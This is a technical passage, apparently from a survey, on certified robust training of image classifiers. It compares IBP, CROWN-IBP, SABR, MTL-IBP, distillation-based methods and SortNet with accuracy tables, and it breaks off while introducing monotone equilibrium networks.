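The average is still a sound bound because both bounds are sound. For example, if IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and CROWN gives 0.1, then β = 1/2 gives −0.2.

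Full CROWN also needs a backward pass for every hidden layer, whereas CROWN-IBP needs only the one from the output layer, with one row of coefficients for each class. With ten classes, that pass takes about as much computation as ten forward passes, regardless of how wide the hidden layers are.

While ε increases, β normally falls from 1 to 0, so the last part of training uses pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues made an exception for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, keeping β at 1 throughout. The table shows their lowest certified errors across three schedules for the clean-loss weight κ, on the largest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures.

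| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

Gowal and colleagues published an IBP error of 68.44% at 8/255, but they told Zhang and colleagues that this result required an extra adversarial training loss and that the error was 73.52% without it.

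The success of CROWN-IBP suggests tight bounds are most useful early in training, when the IBP boxes are far too large. Zhang and colleagues also found CROWN-IBP more reliable than IBP across many smaller architectures, especially when ε rose quickly. But the final switch to IBP matters at large radii. CROWN-IBP (R), which never switches, did worse than IBP at 8/255 in both Jovanović's and Lee's experiments.

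Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much at large radii. When they trained a small MNIST network with a version of the dual method, the norm of the second layer's weights began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, and the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that small weights caused the higher error.

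Zhang and colleagues also found that IBP can give tighter bounds than other methods. When they trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and certified it at ε = 0.3, the certified error was 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the dual method. For example, when w is between 0 and 1, IBP's lower bound for the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 is exactly 1, while CROWN's is only w. IBP's poor tightness scores come from a network trained without IBP.

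### What IBP training does to the weights

Mao and colleagues measured how much training tightens the boxes. They used the local version of propagation tightness τ, which is the width of the smallest possible box divided by the width of the IBP box. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at many radii. Under IBP training, τ rose with the radius and reached 0.98, so the IBP boxes were almost as small as possible. Adversarial training barely changed τ.

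For linear networks, gradient descent on the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation provably does not lower the tightness τ, at least for very small steps. The proof assumes that τ is the same for every input and output, and that the IBP radius is much more sensitive to weight changes than the true radius.

The tightening has a drawback. Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on the same four-layer architecture, though they took the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training, and SABR propagates a smaller box inside the perturbation ball.

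| Method | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, IBP also has the lowest certified accuracy. Its very tight boxes are unnecessary at this radius, because a complete verifier can certify more images on networks with looser boxes and higher accuracy. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest boxes have the highest certified accuracy. This helps explain why IBP did worse than the dual method at small radii and better at large ones.

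Depth and width affect trained networks differently. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that the deeper networks had to give up more flexibility to keep the boxes small. Making a seven-layer network up to 16 times as wide kept raising the certified share, though by less and less, while tightness slowly fell.

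A theorem about linear networks gives one reason why width helps. Suppose the data have many coordinates but vary in only k directions. A layer with k units can then pass on every data point without loss, but it can enlarge a box. If the k directions are random, passing a box through the layer and back multiplies its average radius by about 2k/π under IBP. For k = 100 that is a factor of 64, and even the smallest box that contains all the possible outputs is larger than the original by a factor of 8. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by copying each coordinate.

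Doubling the network's width changed IBP's certified accuracy on test images only slightly, raising it from 55.85% to 56.18% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and lowering it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

### When IBP training provably succeeds

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that IBP training can certify every training example, under these assumptions:

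- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and separates two classes.
- The weights start at random values, and training changes only the first layer.
- Training follows the gradient of the logistic loss in infinitely small steps.
- No two training inputs are parallel as vectors, even after any allowed perturbation.
- The radius ε is small enough, and the hidden layer is wide enough.

With high probability, training then reaches a point where IBP certifies the correct label on the whole ball around every training input. At that point, IBP's certified accuracy on the training set equals the true robust accuracy, since both are 100%.

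For n training inputs with d coordinates, the largest radius ε that the theorem permits shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 · n³). With 1,000 images of 784 pixels, the denominator is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so the theorem covers only radii far smaller than those used in practice.

For larger radii, the proof fails no matter how wide the network is. A wider network can reduce the loss further before many of its ReLUs change state, but it also starts with looser bounds and a higher loss. Both effects grow with the square root of the width, so extra width helps only when ε is small. In the derivation, the required width therefore grows with ε, although a sign in the printed theorem suggests the opposite.

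In experiments with the digits 2 and 5 from MNIST, Wang and colleagues found the same limitation. At ε = 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii the network did no better than guessing. But they kept ε fixed during training, and the theorem doesn't cover the gradual increase in ε that makes IBP work in practice. The theorem also doesn't compare IBP with tighter relaxations, so it can't explain why IBP beats them.

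### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are what hold back tighter relaxations, removing them should let those relaxations win. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The smoothed loss is provably continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided that L does not grow too fast. In the CROWN example, the jump at w = 0 becomes a slope. A σ that is too small leaves the bad local optima in place, and one that is too large flattens the good ones as well.

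Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient by sampling. Their first method measures the loss with random noise added to the weights, then with the same noise subtracted, and compares the two. It repeats this with many noise samples to estimate which directions lower the smoothed loss, without a backward pass. They trained a small three-layer network this way and certified every network with the same complete verifier.

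| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP does better than CROWN in all four comparisons, so weak verifiers alone don't explain the paradox. With smoothing, CROWN does better in all four. This reversal supports the explanation, but it is partly due to IBP getting worse. At 8/255, smoothing lowered the accuracy of both methods, and CROWN did better only because IBP lost more. Smoothed CROWN beat ordinary IBP only at the two small radii.

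The smoothed runs also differed in more than the smoothness of the loss. They started from adversarially trained networks, and each gradient estimate covered only 128 directions in a space of more than 5,000 weights. Even so, some runs took over a week on eight GPUs.

A method that needs less computation averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. Ordinary gradients don't capture jumps, so the average can miss them, and its results are better evidence of sensitivity than of discontinuity. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, this method raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. CROWN was well ahead of IBP's 45.36% even without smoothing, so whether looser bounds train better depends on the network as well as the radius.

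At 8/255, the same five-layer network reached 29.12% with IBP and 25.25% with smoothed CROWN. When Balauca and colleagues started smoothed CROWN training from the IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.25%. CROWN-IBP uses the opposite order, starting with tight bounds and ending with IBP, but both procedures need IBP at some stage to do well at large radii.

Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large ε leaves many more ReLUs undecided, and that only the strong restrictions IBP places on the weights keep certification manageable. They have not tested this directly, and they say it is unknown whether discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. Their method was also too computationally demanding to use on the seven-layer networks that produced the best published results.

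Uneven tuning may account for some of the differences. Kaulen and colleagues found that many published settings for certified training were far from the best available, and that comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading. But when Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with other initialisations, optimisers and learning rates, IBP still performed best. The best methods in Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison all use IBP bounds, but most combine them with adversarial training.

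## How far have later training methods improved certified accuracy?

Plain IBP training had two main faults. It took hundreds or thousands of epochs, because the boxes in an untrained network are huge, and it greatly reduced clean accuracy, because it made the boxes tighter than a good verifier needs. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened training by controlling the width of the boxes from the start. Most later methods kept this approach and recovered clean accuracy by computing part of the training loss from attacked images.

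### Shorter training

Shi and colleagues start with weights that keep the average box width constant. As calculated earlier, an affine layer with n inputs and Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ multiplies the average width by nσ√(2/π). The ReLU after it then halves the average width. This is because random weights make an interval [l, u] and its mirror image [−u, −l] equally likely, and the widths of the two after ReLU add up to u − l. The growth factor per layer is therefore

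(n/2) · σ√(2/π),

which equals 1 when σ = √(2π)/n.

With a common default initialisation, a layer with n inputs widens the boxes by a factor of √n/4, or about 45 when n is 32,768. The new weights are much smaller: for a layer with 500 inputs, their standard deviation σ is 0.005, about a ninth of the usual 1/√n. This stops the boxes from exploding but, like any rescaling of the weights, leaves them just as loose relative to the true outputs.

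IBP training also switches off too many units. A ReLU that is always off has a box of zero width, so training can tighten the bounds by pushing units into this state. But these units contribute nothing to the prediction and pass back no gradient. Batch normalisation counteracts this by centring each unit's values on zero. Earlier IBP networks left it out of some layers, whereas Shi and colleagues put it after every affine layer except the last.

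They also add two penalties to the loss while ε is increasing. One applies when the average box in a layer becomes too wide compared with the input box. If w₀ is the average width at the input and w_i the average width at layer i, the penalty is proportional to

ReLU(c − w₀/w_i),

where c is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the penalty starts when a layer's boxes are more than twice as wide as the input box. The other penalty compares units that are always on with units that are always off, and grows when either group dominates the mean or variance of the layer. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, so the last part of training uses the ordinary IBP loss.

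The table shows how much each change helped on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs of training. The figures are averages over five runs, with IBP alone used for certification.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| convolutional layers | no | no | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| all hidden layers | no | no | 46.20% | 32.99% |
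| all hidden layers | yes | no | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| all hidden layers | no | yes | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| all hidden layers | yes | yes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

More than half of the improvement came from adding batch normalisation to the only non-convolutional hidden layer. The initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small weights also shrink the network's ordinary signals, which may harm training while ε is still close to zero.

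Training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU. They estimate that an accelerated version of CROWN-IBP, which had certified 33.38% with 2,000 epochs, would take about 58 GPU-hours. At 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their method certified 17.64% after 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 15.86% after 800 epochs.

### SABR: a small box around an attacked input

Shi and colleagues still minimised the IBP loss over the whole ball. SABR, which Müller and three co-authors introduced in 2023, computes it over a small part of the ball instead. For each training image x, the algorithm takes these steps:

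1. PGD searches the ball of radius ε for an input x_adv with a high loss.
2. SABR chooses a smaller radius ρε, with ρ between 0 and 1, and moves x_adv just far enough towards x that a box of this radius around it fits inside the ball.
3. IBP propagates the small box through the network.
4. The loss is the cross-entropy of the resulting worst-case logits.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, and ε and ρ are both 0.1. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, SABR moves the centre back to 0.59 and propagates the interval [0.58, 0.60]. Plain IBP would propagate [0.4, 0.6].

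The smaller box reduces the over-regularisation of plain IBP. Melis and colleagues explain that starting from a smaller box reduces IBP's approximation error. Training therefore constrains the weights less to keep the boxes tight, which leaves more freedom to fit the data. SABR becomes adversarial training when ρ = 0 and IBP training when ρ = 1.

SABR's loss is not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. In the earlier two-class example, PGD found a margin of 1.0, the true minimum was 0.4, and IBP on the whole ball gave −0.5. If IBP on the small box gives 0.7, SABR's loss is log(1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.40, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.51.

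### TAPS: interval bounds first, then an attack

IBP's error grows with depth, so TAPS, also from 2023, uses interval bounds in only the first part of the network. IBP propagates the whole input ball through this part and produces a box of possible hidden vectors. PGD then searches the box for the vector that gives the highest loss when passed through the rest of the network.

The box contains hidden vectors that no allowed input can produce, which tends to make the loss too high, while the attack may miss the worst vector in the box, which tends to make the loss too low. These errors can partly cancel, but the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true worst-case loss. TAPS also connects the gradients of its two parts, so the attack's loss can adjust the weights that produced the box. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

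### MTL-IBP: a weighted average of two losses

A simpler method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss at an attacked input:

L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

L_ver is the IBP loss over the ball, L_adv is the cross-entropy at the input that PGD finds, and α is between 0 and 1. In the same example, L_ver is 0.97, L_adv is 0.31, and the true worst-case loss is 0.51. The average is 0.64 with α = 0.5, which is too high, and 0.38 with α = 0.1, which is too low. It equals the true worst-case loss when α is about 0.30, but computing this α requires knowing that loss.

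A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the cross-entropy. With α = 0.5, the margins 1.0 and −0.5 average to 0.25, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.58. The CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

Both losses rise continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as α goes from 0 to 1, and SABR's loss does the same as its box grows. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* calls losses with this property expressive, and argues that being able to set the balance between the attack and IBP losses matters more than how a method combines them.

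The best balance depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the strong settings that Kaulen and colleagues list have α of 0.001 to 0.002 for MTL-IBP and ρ of 0.012 to 0.029 for SABR. At 8/255, α is about 0.2 to 0.5 and ρ is about 0.3 to 0.5. Even an α of 0.002 can affect training, because loose boxes make the IBP loss very large. This agrees with the earlier finding that nearly exact boxes are unnecessary at small radii but help at large ones.

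### Why the certificates remain valid

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP can all minimise a value below the true worst-case loss without making any certificate false. Training only chooses the weights. A sound verifier then checks the whole ball around each test image, and its soundness proof holds for any weights, however they were chosen. A poor training loss can still reduce the number of images the verifier certifies.

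However, these methods recover clean accuracy partly by moving work from training to verification. A low training loss no longer proves anything about the training images, and the finished network needs a stronger verifier. One published MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a SABR network with the published settings, CROWN certified only 46.29% of the images, compared with 62.84% in the original SABR result, which used a complete verifier.

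### Tuning each method equally well

Each of these methods has a dozen or more settings, and researchers often tuned one method more carefully than another in published comparisons. CTBench, a software library and benchmark from 2025, reimplemented the main methods in one system and searched for good settings with up to 250 training runs per benchmark. This raised the certified accuracy of most methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR rose from 62.84% to 63.61%, and MTL-IBP from 63.24% to 64.41%.

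CTBench selected settings only by certified accuracy, though, and clean accuracy sometimes fell. SABR's fell from 79.24% to 77.86%. Neither SABR network is better on both measures, so a ranking based on one network per method depends on how each researcher traded clean accuracy against certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one of them. They found the fronts as follows:

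1. For each method, a search program trained networks with 10 random settings. It then fitted a statistical model to the results and used the model to choose further settings, up to 100 in total.
2. The program estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, because a complete verifier would have been too slow to run on every network.
3. They repeated the search with three random seeds, giving 300 trials per method and benchmark, and merged the three fronts.
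4. They removed near-duplicates and ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier based on branch and bound, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

All the main comparisons use CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers that most recent papers on certified training also use. The hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the attack strength and each method's own trade-off parameters.

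The table compares CTBench with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts to match or beat it. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
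| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
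| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the small radii, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined front of all four methods. SABR generally has higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their highest listed certified accuracies are nearly equal, at 64.49% for SABR and 64.61% for MTL-IBP. Both are more than eight points above plain IBP, so mixing in an attack helps at this radius.

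The older methods also improved. CROWN-IBP gained nearly nine points of clean accuracy and almost four points of certified accuracy over its CTBench results. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to κ, the weight on the clean loss. Gowal and colleagues had lowered κ gradually during training, but later researchers left it out. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when the clean loss kept a large weight for longer.

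### Little progress at the larger radius

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, all four methods have networks on the combined Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP have the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP produced the networks with the highest certified accuracy. For example, one IBP network reached 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy reached 51.87% and 35.74%.

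The differences are small throughout. Shi and colleagues' best IBP network certified 34.97% of the test images in 2021, so the 35.74% is an improvement of less than one percentage point in five years. The results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 are even closer, with plain IBP certifying 94.00%, MTL-IBP 93.73% and SABR 93.55%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on that benchmark.

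Some of the reported accuracy also comes from tuning on the test set. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report their final results. Over hundreds of trials, this favours networks that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice in their main comparison to keep the results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using 20% of the training images as a validation set.

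At 2/255, every front tuned on the validation set was strictly worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 this was true almost everywhere. Part of the loss may come from having fewer training images, but the result still suggests that the figures in the table overestimate accuracy on new images.

Random variation also matters when the leading methods are this close. Kaulen and colleagues retrained selected networks with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. They therefore count a difference from earlier work as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. By this standard, the certified accuracies of tuned SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 do not differ significantly.

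### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It is accurate and hard to attack, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about it. Both methods aim to pass on what the teacher has learned while using IBP to keep the student verifiable.

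De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a distillation penalty to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The penalty compares the last hidden layers of the two networks. Let t_i be the value of the teacher's unit i on the unperturbed image. For the student, CC-Dist forms an interval [l_i, u_i] by moving from the unit's value at the attacked input a fraction α of the way to each of its IBP bounds. The penalty is proportional to

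Σ_i max{(l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²}.

Suppose a student unit equals 1.0 at the attacked input and has IBP bounds [0, 4]. With α = 0.1, the interval is [0.9, 1.3]. If the teacher's value is 1.2, the lower end is further away, so the unit adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty. The penalty pulls the student's values towards the teacher's and shrinks the box around them.

De Palma trained six networks with each method, again using CNN7 and a complete verifier, and reports their average accuracies. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

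| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, clean | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Clean accuracy rose in all four settings. Certified accuracy rose by about half a point to just over one point in three of them, and the gain at 8/255 is within the margin of error. On ImageNet64, clean and certified accuracy are both far above the 16% and 6% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. De Palma also added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP, which improved their clean accuracy at the small radii but made no clear difference at 8/255.

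Melis and colleagues apply distillation to the output instead. Their method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP loss of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss:

L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x, student at x_adv).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unperturbed image, and is zero when they match.

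In ordinary adversarial training, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With distillation, the ideal margin between two classes is finite and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the ideal margin is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

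The student has to be trained on attacked images. In a test without IBP at 2/255, a student that copied the teacher only on unperturbed images had 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student that copied the teacher's answers while under attack reached 73.62%.

AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracies of 79.21%, 53.69% and 40.06% respectively. Melis and colleagues describe these as the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks, but they compare AD-CERT with CTBench and CC-Dist, not with Kaulen and colleagues' tuned networks. On Tiny ImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certified 30.67%, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT beat tuned MTL-IBP by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255,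 differences no larger than the variation between runs.

Tuning matters as much when comparing the two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy at 2/255 and CC-Dist reached 59.80%. With De Palma's settings and teacher, CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, only 0.77 percentage points below AD-CERT.

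Careful tuning without a teacher can also match CC-Dist on this benchmark. One of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, compared with 81.59% and 64.43% for CC-Dist. The comparison somewhat favours SABR, because its network came from a search on the test set, while De Palma's figures are averages over repeated runs. De Palma's experiments show that distillation improves a given method, but not that it beats other methods at their best tuning.

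### The remaining loss of clean accuracy

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best certified networks classify about 80% correctly at 2/255 and 55% at 8/255. De Palma's comparison of one student from each setting with its teacher shows that adversarially trained networks lie in between. The comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, and the certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

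| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

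At 2/255, the student loses about seven points of clean accuracy and less than three points of accuracy under attack, but a verifier can prove that nearly two-thirds of its answers are robust. This could be reasonable where a proof matters more than some extra mistakes. At 8/255, the student loses 23 points of clean accuracy and misclassifies almost half of the unperturbed images. Few applications could tolerate that many errors for a guarantee that covers about a third of the images.

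A better verifier could raise certified accuracy at 2/255 but would hardly change it at 8/255. Over De Palma's six runs at 8/255, CC-Dist averaged 36.40% accuracy under attack and 35.05% certified accuracy. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 1.35 points. At 2/255 the difference is 6.2 points, so some of the images the verifier left undecided may be robust.

Verification time also limits practical use. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 52 seconds per image for the SABR networks on Kaulen and colleagues' front and 7 seconds for the plain IBP networks. De Palma notes that such verifiers are too slow to check each input in a real-time system. A single pass of IBP or CROWN is fast enough, but it proves less about networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want research to return to networks that fast verifiers can certify.

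A deployed verifier also has no correct label to check against, so it can prove that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy on a benchmark estimates how often an answer will be both, provided that new images resemble the test images.

At 8/255, changing the architecture has helped more than changing the training loss. SortNet, a 2022 network, replaces the usual weighted sums and ReLUs with units based on ℓ∞ distances. No output can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, so a prediction is certified if its output exceeds every other by more than 2ε on the unperturbed image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy, about 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, and 54.84% clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At smaller radii, SortNet certified 56.94% on CIFAR-10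 at 2/255 and 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet, both well below the best ReLU networks.

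## How can interval bounds be computed for an equilibrium network?

SortNet changed what each unit of a network computes. Equilibrium networks keep weighted sums and ReLUs but replace the stack of layers with an equation. The output of an equilibrium layer is a vector z that solves

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b).

Here x is the layer's input, U carries it to the units, and W feeds the units' outputs back into the units. A solution is an equilibrium because applying the right-hand side to it leaves it unchanged. A final affine layer, Cz + c, produces the logits. Researchers also call these networks deep equilibrium models (DEQs) or implicit networks.

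### An infinitely deep network with shared weights

One way to look for an equilibrium is to start at z₀ = 0 and repeat

z_{k+1} = σ(Wz_k + Ux + b).

Each repetition acts as one layer of a feed-forward network in which all layers share the same weights and receive the input x. If the outputs converge as the depth grows, their limit is an equilibrium. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) therefore describes an equilibrium network as an approximation to an infinite stack of layers. For a single unit z = ReLU(0.5z + x) with x = 1, the iterates 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approach 2.

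A solver can use any method that finds a root of z − σ(Wz + Ux + b), and many of these methods take fewer steps than going through the layers one by one.

Training needs the gradient of the equilibrium. Let J be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at the equilibrium, which for ReLU are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. If the input changes by a small amount dx, the equilibrium changes by some dz that satisfies dz = J(W dz + U dx). Solving for dz gives

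dz = (I − JW)⁻¹ J U dx.

In the example, this gives a slope of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the equilibrium, 2x. The same argument gives the gradient with respect to the weights. The formula involves only the equilibrium, so training need not store the steps that led to it, whereas ordinary backpropagation stores the output of every layer. This memory saving was a main reason for interest in equilibrium networks.

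Layered networks are a special case of equilibrium networks. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2022) puts the hidden vectors of all layers into one vector z. The matrix W then has nonzero blocks only where one layer feeds the next, so the equilibrium equation can be solved one layer at a time, in order. A general W lets every unit feed every unit, including itself.

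For a general W, however, the equation may have no solution or several. For one unit with w = 2 and x = 1, the equation z = ReLU(2z + 1) has no solution, because the right-hand side is larger than z whenever z ≥ 0. With x = −1, the equation becomes z = ReLU(2z − 1), which has solutions z = 0 and z = 1, so the network's output depends on which one the solver finds. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) calls this a major drawback of general equilibrium networks. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) still counts whether an equilibrium exists, and which one the solver finds if there are several, as basic theoretical questions.

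### Monotone equilibrium networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, restrict W so that there is always exactly one equilibrium. They require that, for some m > 0 and every vector v,

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖².

The network cannot have two different equilibria. If it did, and d were the difference between them, the inputs to the activation would differ by Wd. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so each d_i would equal (Wd)_i times a number between 0 and 1, and therefore d_i² ≤ d_i(Wd)_i. Summing over all units gives ‖d‖² ≤ dᵀWd, or dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ 0. Under the condition on W, this holds only if d is zero. The existence of an equilibrium follows from the theory of monotone operators, which gives these networks their name, monDEQs.

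Many layers satisfy the condition when training begins, but training normally pushes W outside it. Winston and Kolter therefore build W from two other matrices, A and B, which training can change freely:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

Every W of this form satisfies the condition, because vᵀ(B − Bᵀ)v = 0 and vᵀAᵀAv = ‖Av‖², so vᵀ(I − W)v = m‖v‖² + ‖Av‖². Conversely, every W that satisfies the condition has this form.

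For a single unit, the condition is w ≤ 1 − m, so it allows every weight below 1, however negative. Take w = −3 and x = 1. The only equilibrium is 1/4, but repeating z → ReLU(−3z + 1) from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A damped iteration moves only part of the way at each step:

z_{k+1} = ReLU((1 − α)z_k + α(Wz_k + Ux + b)).

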